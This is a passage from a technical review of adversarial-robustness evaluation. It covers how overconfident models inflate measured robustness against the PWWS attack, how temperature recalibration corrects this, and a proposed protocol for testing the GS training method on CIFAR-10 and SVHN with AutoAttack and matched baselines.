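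PWWS chooses which words to replace by measuring how much each affects the model's probabilities. The new model gave its predicted class an average probability of 99.91% even on attacked reviews, compared with 86.04% for the ordinary model. At that level, changing a word hardly moves the probabilities, so the attack cannot identify which words matter. Raina and colleagues confirmed this by making an ordinary model overconfident and comparing the attack's word rankings before and after, which had an average rank correlation of only 0.28.

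To remove the effect, they recalibrated the model's confidence in three steps:

1. Divide the logits by a temperature T, choosing the value that gives the correct labels of a validation set the highest likelihood.
2. Run the attack on this rescaled copy of the model.
3. Test the altered reviews on the original model.

The table gives percentage accuracies under PWWS. For the second row, Raina and colleagues changed only the scale of a trained model's logits.

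| Model | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.42 | 20.46 |
| Ordinary training, logits scaled up afterwards | 59.29 | 20.45 |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 53.03 | 21.36 |
| PGD on embeddings | 26.70 | 26.74 |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 64.45 | 25.20 |
| Danskin's Descent Direction | 61.07 | 23.08 |

The model with scaled-up logits makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so its extra 39 points can't be real robustness. For Danskin's Descent Direction, only 2.7 of the 40.7 points remained after recalibration, and the model was less robust than one trained with plain PGD.

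Gradient normalisation explains most of the apparent gain. Without any attacks in training, it raised accuracy to 53.03%. When Raina and colleagues left it out of Danskin's Descent Direction, or only limited very long gradients, the average probability on attacked reviews returned to about 86%, so the several candidates did not cause the overconfidence.

The extra candidates may still have added a few points. In further runs, three candidates from five PGD steps gave 31.08% after recalibration, and five candidates gave 28.08%. The most comparable single-candidate run, PGD with gradient normalisation, also used five steps and reached 25.20%. However, the standard deviation for three candidates was 4.61 points, and five candidates did no better than three. Raising the number of steps from three to five had a clearer effect, adding 8 points with three candidates.

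An attacker could also try to avoid the misleading probabilities by attacking another model and reusing the altered reviews. Reviews altered to attack the ordinary model reduced the accuracy of Danskin's Descent Direction only to 50.00%, compared with the 23.08% found with recalibration, so transfer attacks alone would have missed most of the illusory robustness.

Recalibration worked less well on underconfident models. Raina and colleagues scaled down an ordinary model's logits until both classes had a probability of almost exactly 50%. Accuracy under PWWS was 25.17% before recalibration and 27.58% after. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack works best reduced accuracy to 20.86%, close to the true figure. A test of GS should likewise search over several scales, in both directions, or use a loss that ignores scale.

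### Evidence that some of the gain is real

Wu and colleagues' best evidence is that N-FGSM and PGD-10 fooled the GS models about equally often during training, which makes the gradient masking seen in catastrophic overfitting unlikely.

The comparison does not rule out the form of the problem that affected GAIRAT, because a poor mixture of wrong classes would weaken both attacks, so their success rates could still agree. A third attack that maximises the lead of a single wrong class would make the comparison much more informative. If it succeeded about as often as the other two, the mixture of classes could not explain the gain.

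The GS models' smoother loss surfaces may be due only to their lower confidence. A fairer comparison would first rescale the logits so all models have the same average confidence on clean images. If the GS models' surfaces were still smoother, lower confidence could not fully explain the difference.

The CIFAR-100 results are some indirect evidence that the gain is real. If GS only weakened the PGD attack without making models more robust, one might expect measured robustness to rise on every dataset, but it nearly always fell on CIFAR-100. This evidence is limited because attacks succeed more often on CIFAR-100 and GS drops fewer images there. Losing training data could also lower robustness enough to hide an inflated result.

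The size of the gain on SVHN is more persuasive. Scaling the logits moved GAIRAT from 7.0 points ahead of standard training to 2.8 points behind, a change of 9.8 points. If GS lost as much relative to its baseline, its 13.3-point gain on WideResNet28-10 would shrink to 3.5 points. A loss of that size would erase the smaller gains, including the 7.7-point gain with PGD-10 on the same network. GS may lose much less than GAIRAT, since it also changes the attack and the number of candidates.

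### A test protocol

A convincing test could start with CIFAR-10 and PreActResNet18, for which a good N-FGSM baseline exists, and then repeat the comparison on SVHN. It needs five training runs, each with its own settings and several random seeds:

| Run | Candidates per image | What enters the update |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1 | Every candidate |
| PGD-6 | 1 | Every candidate |
| GS with one candidate | 1 | Misclassified candidates |
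| GS with four candidates | 4 | Misclassified candidates |
| Shuffled GS | 4 | A random selection of the same size |

Shuffled GS is the random-selection control. At each step, it counts how many candidates of each image fool the model, then shuffles these counts among the images. If the counts for three images are 4, 1 and 0, the images might instead contribute 0, 4 and 1 candidates. The trainer draws that many candidates from each image at random. The update has the same size and the same uneven weights as under GS, but the weights no longer depend on difficulty.

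Choosing misclassified candidates has no value if GS does no better than its shuffled version, and the extra attacks have no value if four candidates do no better than one. These comparisons test different parts of the method, so a good result in one does not make up for a poor result in the other.

The rest of the protocol has five parts:

1. **Validation data.** Set aside 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Use them to choose the learning rate, the number of epochs and the checkpoint, and use the test set only once. The final checkpoint's results should appear too, since they do not depend on this choice.
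2. **Matched computation.** Give every method the same total training time on the same machine, and the same number of trial runs for tuning. If GS with four candidates doubles the time per step, the N-FGSM baseline may train for up to 150 epochs instead of 75, or use a shorter schedule if that does better on the validation images.
3. **A known baseline.** Check that N-FGSM reaches about 48% robust accuracy under de Jorge and colleagues' 50-step PGD test with ten starts. A much lower figure would mean that the baseline needs more tuning before any comparison.
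4. **Attacks.** Run AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images and record the accuracy after each of its four attacks. Also run PGD with logits multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100, and count an image as robust only if every version fails. The attacks should use 32-bit numbers and sum the loss over the batch, because Redgrave and Crum warn that weaker attacks from large batches can make a model look too robust.
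5. **Repetition.** Train each method with at least five random seeds. If the results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Five seeds would then reveal a gain of 2 points, but not one of half a point.

Recording the result after each attack helps identify gradient masking. Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. On three ordinary robust models, the first PGD version found most of the errors, and the targeted version added 1.5 to 4 points to the attack success rate. FAB and Square Attack together added at most 0.2 points. On a fourth model, whose defence relies on obfuscated gradients, the targeted version added about 11 points and Square Attack another 10. A large increase at the targeted stage would suggest that a GS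 model has GAIRAT's problem, while one from Square Attack would point to gradients that are unreliable in general.

The first two attacks are enough for choosing checkpoints. For a PreActResNet-18, they took 139 seconds per 1,000 images on one RTX A6000 GPU, compared with 548 seconds for all four. The final test should still use all four, because a new selection rule might mask gradients.

Even AutoAttack does not find every error. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that temporarily allows perturbations beyond the budget and then brings them back within it. The attack succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 105 robust models, and cut the time for forward passes by a factor of 38 and for backward passes by a factor of 16. Adding it to the test would therefore take little extra time.

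A full AutoAttack run on 10,000 images takes about an hour and a half for a PreActResNet-18 at the speed Melis and colleagues measured. Testing five seeds of each of the five methods would take about 38 hours on one GPU.
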